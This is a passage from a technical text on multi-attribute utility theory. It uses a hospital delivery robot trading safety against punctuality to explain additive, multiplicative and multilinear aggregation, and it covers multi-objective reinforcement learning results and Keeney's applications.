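Violations are easy to miss because preferences on each attribute can look consistent when considered separately. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, found one in their own preferences about where to live. Other things being equal, they always preferred a farm over a city apartment, a 20-minute ride to work over an hour's ride, and a home near a fast train line over one far from it. When both homes were near the train, they ranked the farm with the long ride above the apartment with the short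 ride. When both were far from it, they ranked the apartment higher. An additive function cannot reproduce this reversal, because being near the train adds the same amount to the utility of both homes.

Distance, delay and noise could interact in the same way for the hospital robot. An extra half metre of room may well be worth a ten-second delay if the robot is silent, but it may not be if the robot hums, because people hear it coming. With five attributes, an analyst would otherwise have to check 30 groups for independence. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if overlapping groups each pass the independence check, so do the larger and smaller groups built from them, so it is enough to check the ten pairs.

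With only two attributes, as in the corridor, preferential independence is too weak to guarantee an additive form, so *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* also requires the Thomsen condition, under which two indifferences of a certain form must imply a third. The rule that adds the lower of the two scores to their total violates this condition, so no sum can reproduce its ranking. The rule makes (0.2, 0.6) exactly as good as (0.4, 0.3), and (0.4, 0.8) exactly as good as (0.5, 0.6). If the ranking came from a sum, we could write both indifferences as equations, add them, and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, which would make (0.2, 0.8) exactly as good as (0.5, 0.3). But the rule gives these options 1.2 and 1.1.

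### When outcomes are uncertain

A function that correctly ranks outcomes known for certain may still rank gambles wrongly. For positive scores, the product ranks certain outcomes exactly as the sum of logarithms does, but the two can rank gambles differently. Suppose one coin toss yields (1, 1) or (0.1, 0.1), and another yields (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1). The average product is 0.505 for the first and 0.1 for the second, but the average sum of logarithms is the same for both. The preferences of someone who maximises the expected product therefore fit a sum only when outcomes are certain. Winterfeldt and Fischer note that preferences that fit a sum for gambles must also fit one for certain outcomes, since a certain outcome is a gamble with a single result.

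Under risk, an agent can add up the utilities of separate objectives only if the objectives meet a condition called additive independence, which Peter Fishburn formulated in 1965. Preferences must depend only on the probabilities of each objective's own levels, not on which levels occur together. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* gives the theorem from Keeney and Raiffa's book that a utility function for two attributes is additive if and only if the attributes are additive independent.

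The test for it uses two coin tosses. The first yields the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both, which is (1, 1) or (0, 0). The second yields (1, 0) or (0, 1). In both gambles, each objective has an even chance of its best level and an even chance of its worst. A weighted sum gives both gambles the value 0.5, whatever the weights, so an additive agent must be indifferent between them. The same must hold when we replace the best levels with any other levels y and z. Writing 0 for the worst level of each attribute, the indifference is

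½u(y, z) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(y, 0) + ½u(0, z)

If we set u(0, 0) to 0, this becomes u(y, z) = u(y, 0) + u(0, z), a function of y plus a function of z. Conversely, any such sum gives both gambles the same value because each level has the same probability in both.

Many people's preferences about ordinary goods fail the test. Winterfeldt and Fischer offer a choice between two coin tosses. The first yields either a large sum of money and a new Porsche, or almost no money and a twelve-year-old Volkswagen. The second yields either the large sum and the Volkswagen, or almost no money and the Porsche. They expect most people to choose the second, because it always yields something good.

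Suppose a safety score of 0 means the robot hits someone, and a task score of 0 means the medicine arrives late. Under the first coin toss, either everything goes well or the robot hits someone and arrives late. Under the second, it either hits someone and arrives on time, or hits nobody and arrives late. The person in the corridor has the same even chance of being hit in both cases, so has no reason to care which gamble the robot takes. A hospital might still prefer the second, because two failures at once could overload a nurse who must treat the injured person and also do without the medicine. Another hospital might prefer the first because it dislikes that, under the second, every injury comes with a delivery that counts as a success. Indifference between the gambles seems defensible if the two harms fall on different people and neither makes the other worse.

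A sum is much harder to defend when a designer splits safety into two attributes, such as distance from people and speed. Consider two coin tosses that determine how the robot passes a person. In the first, it passes either far away and slowly or close by and fast. In the second, it passes either far away and fast or close by and slowly. A sum rates the two tosses equally, although only the first can lead to a pass that is both close and fast, which is the one likely to injure somebody. The remedy is to combine distance and speed into one attribute, such as the force of a possible impact, before adding anything.

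Additive models can predict people's judgements well despite such violations. Winterfeldt and Fischer report a study of students who judged apartments described by 14 attributes. The students' preferences fitted an additive model when outcomes were certain but violated additive independence for gambles. An additive model still predicted their overall ratings of gambles fairly well. In a study of risky job offers, six of ten subjects departed from additivity by small but statistically significant amounts. Additive and non-additive models predicted their judgements about equally well, with average correlations in the mid-0.90s.

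High correlations are weak evidence for using a sum where safety is at stake. For options spread evenly over all pairs of scores between 0 and 1, the sum and the product of the two scores have a correlation of 0.93. Yet the two functions lead to different choices in the corridor, and they differ most when one score is near zero. Winterfeldt and Fischer warn that tests can rule a model out but never confirm it, because the axioms cover infinitely many comparisons.

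### What a weight means

A weight gives the value of moving one attribute from the worst level under consideration to the best, as a fraction of the value of moving all the attributes from worst to best. The ratio of two weights is therefore a rate of exchange between two such improvements. People often read a weight instead as a measure of how important an objective is, and *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026), a set of test problems for learning agents, defines its weights this way. But "safety is twice as important as punctuality" does not determine any weights until someone specifies how much safety is being compared with how much punctuality.

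Winterfeldt and Fischer show how a single indifference between two options determines the ratio of two weights. For example, suppose the hospital regards Fast, with scores (0.3, 1.0), and Wait, with scores (1.0, 0.1), as equally good. With w as the safety weight, we have

0.3w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1.0w + 0.1(1 − w)

so 0.9(1 − w) = 0.7w, and w = 0.5625. Nobody had to say how important safety is. The hospital only had to judge that a gain of 0.7 in safety exactly makes up for a loss of 0.9 on the task.

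Swing weighting is a common way to obtain such judgements. Suppose the robot's smallest distance to any person can range from 0 to 2 metres and the delivery time from 4 to 8 minutes. The analyst asks the hospital to imagine the worst run, in which the robot touches someone and takes 8 minutes, and to choose one attribute to improve to its best level. If the hospital chooses distance, the move from 0 to 2 metres gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the move from 8 to 4 minutes should get by comparison, and the hospital answers 67. Dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for time.

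We assume for simplicity that both utility functions are straight lines. These weights then make 2 metres worth as much as 6 minutes, or 3 minutes per metre. If the designers later learn that the robot's hardware always keeps it at least a metre away, they may rescale distance so that 1 metre scores 0 and 2 metres scores 1. The hospital's preferences have not changed, so the full range of distance is now worth only 3 minutes, compared with 4 for the full range of time, and the correct weights are 3/7 and 4/7. The table shows what happens to two options if the designers forget to change the weights.

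| Distance range and weights | Distance weight | Time weight | Pass at 1.2 m, 5 minutes | Pass at 1.7 m, 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m, original weights | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 (highest) | 0.61 |
| 1 to 2 m, original weights kept | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 (highest) |
| 1 to 2 m, corrected weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.51 (highest) | 0.44 |

The slower pass takes two extra minutes and offers an extra half metre, which the hospital values at a minute and a half, so it should lose. Keeping the old weights after the range narrows doubles the value of a metre to 6 minutes, and the slower pass wins. The mistake favours distance here, but if the designers widened the range to allow for distances up to 4 metres and kept the old weights, each metre would count for half as much as the hospital intended. Adding a very safe option to the list and rescaling can therefore weaken a safety objective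 even though its weight stays the same.

Learning algorithms can also change the trade-off rate between objectives, though less visibly. Many of them rescale each objective's signal during training so that no objective dominates the others. If the algorithm applies the weights after rescaling, an objective whose signal varies a lot counts for less per unit than its weight suggests.

Lotteries can be used to check the weights. Panchal gives the weight of an attribute as the utility of an outcome with that attribute at its best level and the other at its worst. In the first version of the example, the hospital should be indifferent between a pass at 2 metres that takes 8 minutes and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 2 metres and 4 minutes and a 40 per cent chance of contact and 8 minutes. A separate question about time should give a weight of 0.4. If it gives 0.7 instead, the two weights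 add up to 1.3, but the best outcome has a utility of only 1. The hospital's preferences then do not fit a weighted sum, and normalising the weights to add up to 1 would only hide this.

### Options that no weights select

Even with carefully elicited weights, choosing the option with the highest sum can exclude one that people have good reason to want. The table gives the corridor totals for several safety weights, with the remaining weight on the task.

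| Safety weight | Fast | Moderate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.72 (highest) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 (highest) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.5625 | 0.606 (tied) | 0.600 | 0.606 (tied) |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 (highest) |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 (highest) |

Moderate never has the highest total. Both its scores are 0.6, so its total is 0.6 whatever the weights. As the safety weight rises, the total for Fast falls and the total for Wait rises, and the two totals cross at a value of 0.606. One of them is therefore always higher than Moderate's, although neither option dominates Moderate. An engineer who keeps raising the safety weight to make the robot slow down will see it switch abruptly from driving at full speed to standing still.

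The reason is visible on a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and task on the vertical axis. For given weights, all the points with the same total lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it reaches the last option. The segment from Fast to Wait passes through (0.6, 0.614), just above Moderate at (0.6, 0.6). Whatever its slope, the line therefore passes Moderate before it has passed both Fast and Wait, so Moderate never has the highest total.

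The convex hull of a set of options is the set of all points we can reach by averaging them. A sum selects only options on the hull's outer edge, so it never selects Moderate, which lies inside the hull of the three options. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) instead uses "convex hull" to mean the set of policies that are best under some weighted sum.

A difference of 0.01 in an option's scores can determine whether any weights select it. No weights select Moderate with its current scores, but if it scored 0.61 on both objectives, it would win for safety weights between 0.557 and 0.567. A designer who tried weights in steps of 0.05 would miss this range.

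Whether this is a flaw depends on what the scores are. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the hospital is indifferent between the coin tosses in the test, then its own preferences rank Fast or Wait above Moderate, and the sum's ranking is correct. If the hospital looks at the three options and firmly chooses Moderate, its preferences are not a weighted sum of these scores. The designers should then look for another function or revise the scores, because no adjustment of the weights will reproduce the hospital's choice.

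### Randomising between options

The problem disappears, at least in theory, if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it takes Fast with probability 4/7 and Wait with probability 3/7. Its average scores are then (0.6, 0.614), so this mixture dominates Moderate on average. The sum still cannot select Moderate, but a designer who cares only about average scores has no reason to want it.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) assumes that an agent serving two people may pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. Under this assumption, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. This result is related to Harsanyi's argument for summing utilities. However, the weights may include zero. If one person's weight is zero, policies can tie even when some serve that person worse, so the agent may neglect that person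 without benefiting the other.

Grand-Clément proves a stronger version for Markov decision processes in which all the objectives share the same transition probabilities. In these processes, the average returns that randomised policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum in which all the weights are positive.

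Maximising a weighted sum does not require the robot to randomise. At a safety weight of 0.5625, Fast, Wait and every mixture of them have the same total, and at any other weight one of the pure options has the highest total. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows the same pattern when the objectives are long-run averages. A weighted sum always has an optimum at a corner of the Pareto front. The policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, and randomising in that state alone reaches the points between them. A designer who wants a particular point between two corners must choose the mixing probability another way, such as with a non-linear function.

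The mixed policy also raises practical objections. In four passes out of seven, it sends the robot down the corridor at full speed, exposing the people it meets to Fast's risks. The robot never slows down and steers around anyone. If the hospital wanted Moderate because each person deserves a reasonable margin on each pass, the mixed policy does not provide that margin, even if its averages are good. Grand-Clément adds that randomised policies are hard to explain to the people who work with them, since a random-number generator makes part of the decision. If a nurse asked why the robot stopped yesterday but not today, the full explanation would be chance.

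### Results from learning agents

For learning agents, the main attraction of the sum is computational. Averages and sums over time are both linear, so the designer can apply the weights to the rewards at each step:

w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂] = E[(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) + γ(w₁r₁′ + w₂r₂′) + …]

where r′ stands for the rewards at the second step. The right-hand side is the expected return of an ordinary problem with one reward, and all the standard algorithms apply. This also depends on shared transition probabilities. If the hospital wanted good results under two different models of how pedestrians react, finding the policy with the best equal-weight sum would be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément notes, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

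Non-linear functions make learning harder even with shared transitions. An algorithm that improves a policy step by step must estimate how the aggregated value changes, and errors in the estimated returns can bias this estimate even when they average to zero. For the logarithm, the slope at a return of 0.5 is 1/0.5 = 2. If the agent estimates the return as 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, the slopes are 2.5 and 1.67, which average 2.08 instead of 2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this bias made earlier methods need far more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper presents a way of combining small and large batches of data that removes the need for these extra samples. The number of samples then grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, as it does with a single reward, so halving the error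 takes about four times as much data. This weakens the computational argument for using a sum, at least in theory.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares the sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, a common non-linear alternative. The Chebyshev rule uses a reference point slightly better than the best value of every objective. It multiplies an option's shortfall from that point on each objective by the objective's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and (1, 1) as the reference point, the largest unweighted shortfalls in the corridor example are 0.7 for Fast, 0.4 for Moderate and 0.9 for Wait, so the rule chooses Moderate.

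The first test was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or travel further for a larger one. This version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and the intermediate ones lie inside the convex hull, as Moderate does. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent with each of 11 sets of weights for 400,000 steps and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sum found two solutions, the nearest treasure and the furthest. Chebyshev scalarisation found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated solutions while it learns, found nine.

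Hypervolume, a standard measure of success, barely reflects the difference. It is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed poor reference point. The sum found only the two extreme solutions but still reached a hypervolume of 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97 per cent. A designer who looked only at hypervolume would not learn that the sum had missed every compromise.

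In the second test, Four-Room, the ranking was reversed. The agent collects objects of three kinds on its way to a goal, and the full set of Pareto-optimal solutions is unknown. Over 64 sets of weights, the sum achieved a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation, and found more solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. In both tests, agents lost good solutions that they had found earlier in training. Thus, even when a method can select a solution in principle, a learning algorithm may not find it or keep it. Chebyshev scalarisation's result in Deep Sea Treasure, three solutions out of ten, is another example.

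*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better results for the sum on a simulated running robot with two objectives, with a hypervolume of 1.24 × 10⁸ compared with 1.00 × 10⁸ for a smoothed Chebyshev function. This is weak evidence about Chebyshev scalarisation itself, because the experiment applied the function to the rewards at each step instead of the return. The formula as printed also favours the larger weighted gain, whereas Chebyshev scalarisation is meant to reduce the larger weighted shortfall.

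Some of the failures blamed on the sum may occur because the algorithm adds the objectives too early. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour. If an action improves safety by 3 and worsens the task by 3, an equal-weight sum gives it an advantage of zero, and the agent learns from neither effect. In the paper's experiments, adding the objectives early removed 60 to 65 per cent of the total signal in each update. The objectives pulled the policy in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps.

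Ambadkar and colleagues limit the size of the update for each objective separately and apply the weights only afterwards. With up to nine objectives, a single network trained this way found wider and better sets of trade-offs than earlier methods, some of which maintained about 200 networks. They present this as a success for linear weights, which it largely is, although the limit on each update is non-linear, so training is no longer guided by a plain weighted sum. Their agents also use randomised policies, for which, given the convexity results, a weighted sum misses few trade-offs.

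A weighted sum can still miss good compromises when an agent must commit to one definite plan. In GraphAllocBench, an agent divides resources such as water, food and labour among a city's needs, and Jiang and colleagues evaluate each policy without randomisation. Some of the problems deliberately include good compromises inside the convex hull, and for these they use a smoothed Chebyshev function. That function can also fail, as *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows with an example using deterministic policies, where no weights make a certain Pareto-optimal policy the best choice.

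### Compensation at a constant rate

Besides being easy to learn, a sum is easy to inspect. With equal weights, Fast's total of 0.65 consists of 0.15 from safety and 0.50 from the task, so anyone can see that speed decided the choice. The hospital can dispute a weight by pointing to a specific exchange, such as three minutes for a metre, and an engineer can change the weight without redesigning anything else.

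The main objection to additive aggregation concerns this constant rate of exchange. Suppose a collision subtracts 1,000 points and a punctual delivery adds 1. For a fleet that makes 2,000 deliveries a day, the sum would then count a driving style that made all of them punctual instead of late as an improvement, even if it caused one extra collision every day. Raising the penalty to 10,000 only moves the break-even point to one extra collision every five days. Designers of rewards for self-driving cars face the same problem when they set the penalty for a crash. Very large weights are at best an imperfect substitute for strict priority.

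Defenders of the sum can reply that the problem lies in the utility functions. The safety score need not fall at a constant rate as the robot approaches someone. If the score is the logarithm of the distance, it falls without limit as the distance approaches zero, so saving a few minutes cannot make up for contact. A sum of suitably curved scores can therefore limit compensation between certain outcomes.

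This solution fails under uncertainty. If contact has a score of minus infinity, so does the average score of every option with any chance of contact. The robot then cannot rank a careful pass above a reckless one. To do so, it needs a finite score for contact, but then enough punctual deliveries will again outweigh a collision.

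## Multiplicative and multilinear aggregation

Under a weighted sum, an extra point of safety is worth the same whether the medicine arrives on time or late. If a hospital's preferences differ between those cases, it needs a function in which the value of improving one score can depend on another. The plain product has this property, but it rates the latest possible delivery as badly as a collision, even if nobody is hurt, because a zero on either objective makes the whole product zero. In the early 1970s, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney derived a family of functions that includes the weighted sum and has the plain product as a limit. The family requires a weaker condition than additive independence, so it fits a wider range of preferences.

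### Utility independence

Keeney introduced utility independence in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971). One objective is utility independent of the others if preferences over gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Panchal describes a test. Suppose a delivery takes 4 minutes, and a coin toss decides whether the robot passes a patient at half a metre or at 2 metres. The analyst asks the hospital which certain distance would be exactly as good as the toss, and the hospital says 1 metre. The analyst then changes the delivery time to 8 minutes and asks again. If the answer is still 1 metre, and the answers for other gambles also stay the same when the delivery time changes, distance is utility independent of time. Time may still fail to be utility independent of distance, so the analyst must also ask about gambles on time at fixed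 distances.

A hospital can pass both tests and still care more about distance when the delivery is punctual than when it is late. Additive independence rules this out. Only the hospital's attitude to gambles over distance has to stay the same in both cases. Keeney (1976) notes in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that utility independence is stronger than preferential independence.

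The condition can fail, as Tamura (1986) shows in *Multiobjective Decision Making* with the example of a country's environment and its consumption. When consumption is high, people hardly mind the first loss of environmental quality but mind the last losses a great deal. When consumption is low, every loss matters about equally. Their attitude to environmental gambles therefore depends on how much they consume. Tamura proposes assessing the utility of the environment at several levels of consumption and interpolating between the results, which requires asking more questions.

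If safety and task are each utility independent of the other, we can derive the form of the utility function. Preferences over gambles determine a utility function except for its unit and zero point. Since the hospital's preferences over safety gambles are the same at every task level, overall utility at each task level must be a straight-line function of the same safety score u₁. Likewise, at each safety level it must be a straight-line function of the same task score u₂.

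Now give the outcome (0, 0) utility 0 and the outcome (1, 1) utility 1, and write k₁ for the utility of (1, 0) and k₂ for the utility of (0, 1). With safety at its worst, utility rises from 0 to k₂ as the task score rises, so it equals k₂u₂. With safety at its best, it rises from k₁ to 1, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. At any safety score u₁ in between, utility lies a fraction u₁ of the way from the first line to the second:

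u = (1 − u₁)k₂u₂ + u₁[k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂]

which simplifies to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The hospital therefore needs to supply only two single-objective utility functions and two constants. It can give each constant as a probability by answering the same lottery questions used to check the weights in a weighted sum. Answers of 0.6 and 0.7, which no weighted sum fits, give the utility function 0.6u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.3u₁u₂.

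*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes how Keeney applied the method to a real problem at the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, where a nurse ordered blood for the blood bank. If she ordered too little, doctors' requests went unmet, and if she ordered too much, some blood passed its legal lifetime of 21 days. Keeney checked that her preferences met the utility independence conditions, then built a two-attribute function that he judged a reasonably good representation of them. The nurse had no formal scientific training, and he came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. The evidence that the function was right is thin, since it rests on one nurse and Keeney's own judgment, but the case suggests that ordinary staff can answer the questions needed to build one.

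### Keeney's theorem and the constant K

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, writes the strength of the interaction as a single constant. In the notation used here, it is

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

When K is not zero, multiplying the utility function by K and adding 1 turns it into a product:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)

Keeney later extended this to any number of objectives. Under conditions given below, the utility function is either a weighted sum or

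1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each kᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the utility of an outcome with objective i at its best and all the others at their worst. K is the non-zero number above −1 that gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1, so it solves 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)…(1 + Kkₙ). If three objectives each have a constant of 0.2, K is about 2.81.

With three or more objectives, the theorem needs as many assumptions as there are objectives. Suppose the robot's objectives are safety, task, quiet and battery. Safety must be utility independent of the other three, and the trade-off between safety and any one of the others must not depend on the remaining two. In *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), Keeney argues that decision-makers can judge whether such assumptions suit their problem, because each involves only a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one.

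These few assumptions are enough because together they imply further independence conditions. If safety is utility independent of everything else and its trade-off with quiet does not depend on the other objectives, then preferences over gambles on safety and quiet together do not depend on the others either. Keeney also proves that when two overlapping groups of objectives are each utility independent of the rest, so is their union. An analyst can therefore treat a group as one objective and apply the two-objective result repeatedly, splitting off one factor at a time.

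If the constants add up to less than 1, K is positive and the objectives are complements, so each is worth more when the others go well, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative and the objectives are substitutes, so each matters most when the others go badly, as with two keys to the same door. If they add up to exactly 1, K is 0 and the function is a weighted sum.

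Suppose the hospital sets both k₁ and k₂ to 0.2 in the corridor. K is then 0.6/0.04 = 15. Fast, with scores (0.3, 1.0), has utility 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.44. Moderate has 0.456 and Wait has 0.28, so the robot slows down and steers around the people. The table shows how the result changes with the constants. Its last two columns give the average utilities in the coin-toss test for the all-or-nothing toss, (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the one-of-each toss, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

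| k₁ = k₂ | K | Fast | Moderate | Wait | All-or-nothing toss | One-of-each toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain product) | No finite value | 0.30 | 0.36 (highest) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.456 (highest) | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (weighted sum) | 0 | 0.65 (highest) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.94 | 0.86 (highest) | 0.744 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The plain product is the limit in which neither objective has any value alone. When both constants are 0.2, Moderate leads by a small margin, and Fast overtakes it once they exceed about 0.27. The constants can also differ. With k₂ at 0.3, the robot chooses Fast while k₁ is below about 0.33, Moderate from there to about 0.50, and Wait above that. Raising the safety constant therefore makes the robot slow down before it stops, which cannot happen with any weighted sum of these scores.

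### When "nothing" includes an injury

Setting both constants to 0.2 also gives the robot preferences that the hospital may not want. The robot values the all-or-nothing toss at 0.5 and the one-of-each toss at 0.2, so it strongly prefers the first. But if a safety score of 0 again means that the robot hits someone, the chance of a collision is 50 per cent in both tosses. The robot would still prefer an all-or-nothing gamble with only a 21 per cent chance of the good outcome, which means it would accept a 79 per cent chance of hitting someone to avoid the one-of-each toss.

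The preference arises because a collision lowers utility less when the delivery has already failed. It lowers utility by 0.8 (from 1 to 0.2) if the medicine is on time, but by only 0.2 (from 0.2 to 0) if the medicine is as late as possible. The robot therefore becomes less careful as it falls behind schedule. Starting from Wait's scores of 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for the task, raising the task score to 0.2 makes up for a fall in safety to 0.75. Under the equal-weight sum, it makes up for a fall only to 0.9.

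With a negative K, the effect of a collision on utility still depends on the delivery, but in the opposite direction. If both constants are 0.8, a collision lowers utility by 0.8 when the medicine is late and by 0.2 when it is on time, so the robot takes less care on runs that are going well. The person in the corridor has no reason to accept either pattern, since a broken wrist hurts just as much whether or not the medicine is late. This is a strong argument for K = 0 when one objective is harm to a bystander and the other is the robot's task. A hospital could still argue for a negative K if a collision combined with late medicine would overwhelm the ward, but it should be able to identify that extra harm.

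Treating attributes as substitutes makes much more sense within safety itself, where a weighted sum of distance and speed ignores the special danger of a pass that is both close and fast. Suppose distance scores run from 0 for close to 1 for far, and speed scores from 0 for fast to 1 for slow. With both constants at 0.8, the all-or-nothing toss, between a far, slow pass and a close, fast one, is worth 0.5. The one-of-each toss, between a far, fast pass and a close, slow one, is worth 0.8, and safety requires this order. *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* examines mixex utility, a wider class of functions with this preference. These functions imply aversion to any gamble that involves several attributes at once, and they can also represent preferences that violate utility independence.

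When K is not 0, the average utility of a gamble depends on how the scores vary together. It includes the average of the product u₁u₂, which is higher when good scores on both objectives occur in the same outcome. Keeney shows that if the two attributes vary independently, an analyst can replace each uncertain attribute with the certain level that is equally good, and then calculate the utility once. This shortcut would often fail in a crowded corridor, which usually both delays the robot and makes it more dangerous.

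### Vetoes, negative scores and missing bounds

Under the plain product, a zero on any objective makes overall utility zero. Bossert and Peters derive the product from a weak form of utility independence and the requirement that the worst level of certain attributes makes the whole outcome as bad as possible. For two objectives, utility independence makes overall utility a straight-line function of the safety score at each task level. If utility must be zero whenever the safety score is zero, the task level can change only the line's slope, so utility is a product.

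Designers rarely want every objective to have a veto. Once the medicine is certain to arrive as late as possible, the product is zero whether or not the robot hits anyone, so the robot has no reason to be careful. Keeney's form removes the vetoes when the constants are positive, but then punctuality can compensate for a collision. With both constants at 0.2, a punctual run that ends in a collision has utility 0.2, while a run with a safety score of 0.9 and the latest possible delivery has only 0.18.

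A designer can keep the veto for safety alone by setting k₂ to 0 and k₁ above 0, which gives

u = u₁[k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂]

With k₁ at 0.5, Fast has utility 0.30, Moderate 0.48 and Wait 0.55, so the robot stops. A collision now has utility 0 however punctual the delivery, and a late delivery without a collision keeps some value. But this veto applies only when the collision is certain. Given a choice between Wait and a gamble that yields either perfect scores on both objectives or a collision, the robot prefers the gamble as long as the chance of a collision is below 45 per cent, because the gamble's expected utility is then above 0.55.

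Multiplicative forms can also fail when scores are negative. Designers often record harm as a penalty below zero, and the product of two negative scores is positive. Under the plain product, the scores (−0.5, −0.4) give 0.20 and rank above (0.3, 0.5), which gives 0.15. Keeney's form works for slightly negative scores but fails for lower ones. With both constants at 0.2 and K at 15, each factor is 1 + 3uᵢ, which is negative for any score below −1/3. The scores (−1, −1) then have a utility of 0.2, higher than the utility of (0, 0). If only safety is at −1, raising the task score from 0 to 1 lowers utility from −0.2 to −0.6, so a robot that has just done serious harm gets a higher utility by delivering late.

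The problem persists when utilities are unbounded, though not when scores stay between 0 and 1. If K is positive and utility can fall without limit, the left-hand side of Keeney's formula, 1 + Ku, eventually becomes negative. At least one factor in the product must then be negative, which reverses preferences over the remaining objectives. If K is negative, the same thing happens when utility rises without limit. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) proves, for the multiplicative form and a more general one called quasi-additive, that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either some preferences reverse or the function must be additive. A designer who wants to multiply scores must therefore decide in advance what counts as the worst possible harm, and any greater harm will get the same score.

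### The multilinear form

Keeney's product has only one K, so either every pair of objectives consists of complements or every pair consists of substitutes. The multilinear form drops this restriction. For three objectives it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

In the multilinear form, each pair of objectives has its own interaction constant, and so does the group of three. The multiplicative form is the special case in which k₁₂ = Kk₁k₂, k₁₂₃ = K²k₁k₂k₃ and so on. The multilinear form requires each objective to be utility independent of all the others, but the trade-off between two objectives can depend on the level of a third.

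The drawback of the multilinear form is the number of questions it requires. Keeney shows that, besides the single-objective utility functions, the analyst needs the utility of every combination of best and worst levels. With n objectives there are 2ⁿ such combinations. The all-worst and all-best combinations have utilities 0 and 1 by convention, so the analyst must ask about the other 2ⁿ − 2.

| Objectives | Constants in the multiplicative form | Constants in the multilinear form |
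|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 |

Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for about four or more attributes. He adds that they may be good approximations even when their conditions do not hold exactly, and that an analyst can fit different functions to separate regions of the attribute space. The multilinear form is manageable with three attributes. Yntema and Klem used it to measure how safe twenty US Air Force pilots considered various landing conditions. The attributes were cloud ceiling, from 100 to 5,000 feet; visibility, from a quarter of a mile to 5 miles; and remaining fuel, from 15 to 250 gallons. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and found the results satisfactory. Choices between situations known for certain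 are a lenient test, however, because additive models often predict them well too.

Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions*, describes a cheaper way to let interactions differ, which is to nest one function inside another. For the robot, an inner function could combine distance d and speed v into a safety score, and an outer one could add the task score t:

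safety = 0.8d + 0.8v − 0.6dv

u = 0.6 × safety + 0.4t

This takes at most four constants, two for each function, compared with six for the full multilinear form. Moving from close to far is worth 0.48 when the robot is fast and 0.12 when it is slow, so the hospital would accept four times as much delay for extra room around a fast robot. The value of avoiding a dangerous pass does not depend on whether the delivery is late, because safety and task are added. The full multilinear form is worth the extra questions when no such grouping keeps interacting objectives together, the objectives are few, and a wrong trade-off would have serious consequences.

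### The Mexico City airport study

The best-known early application of the multiplicative form was a six-objective analysis of how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the twentieth century. In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works was preparing its advice to the president on this question. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) report in *Airport Development for Mexico City* that they and a third consultant, Richard de Neufville, spent 50 working days on the analysis with the ministry.

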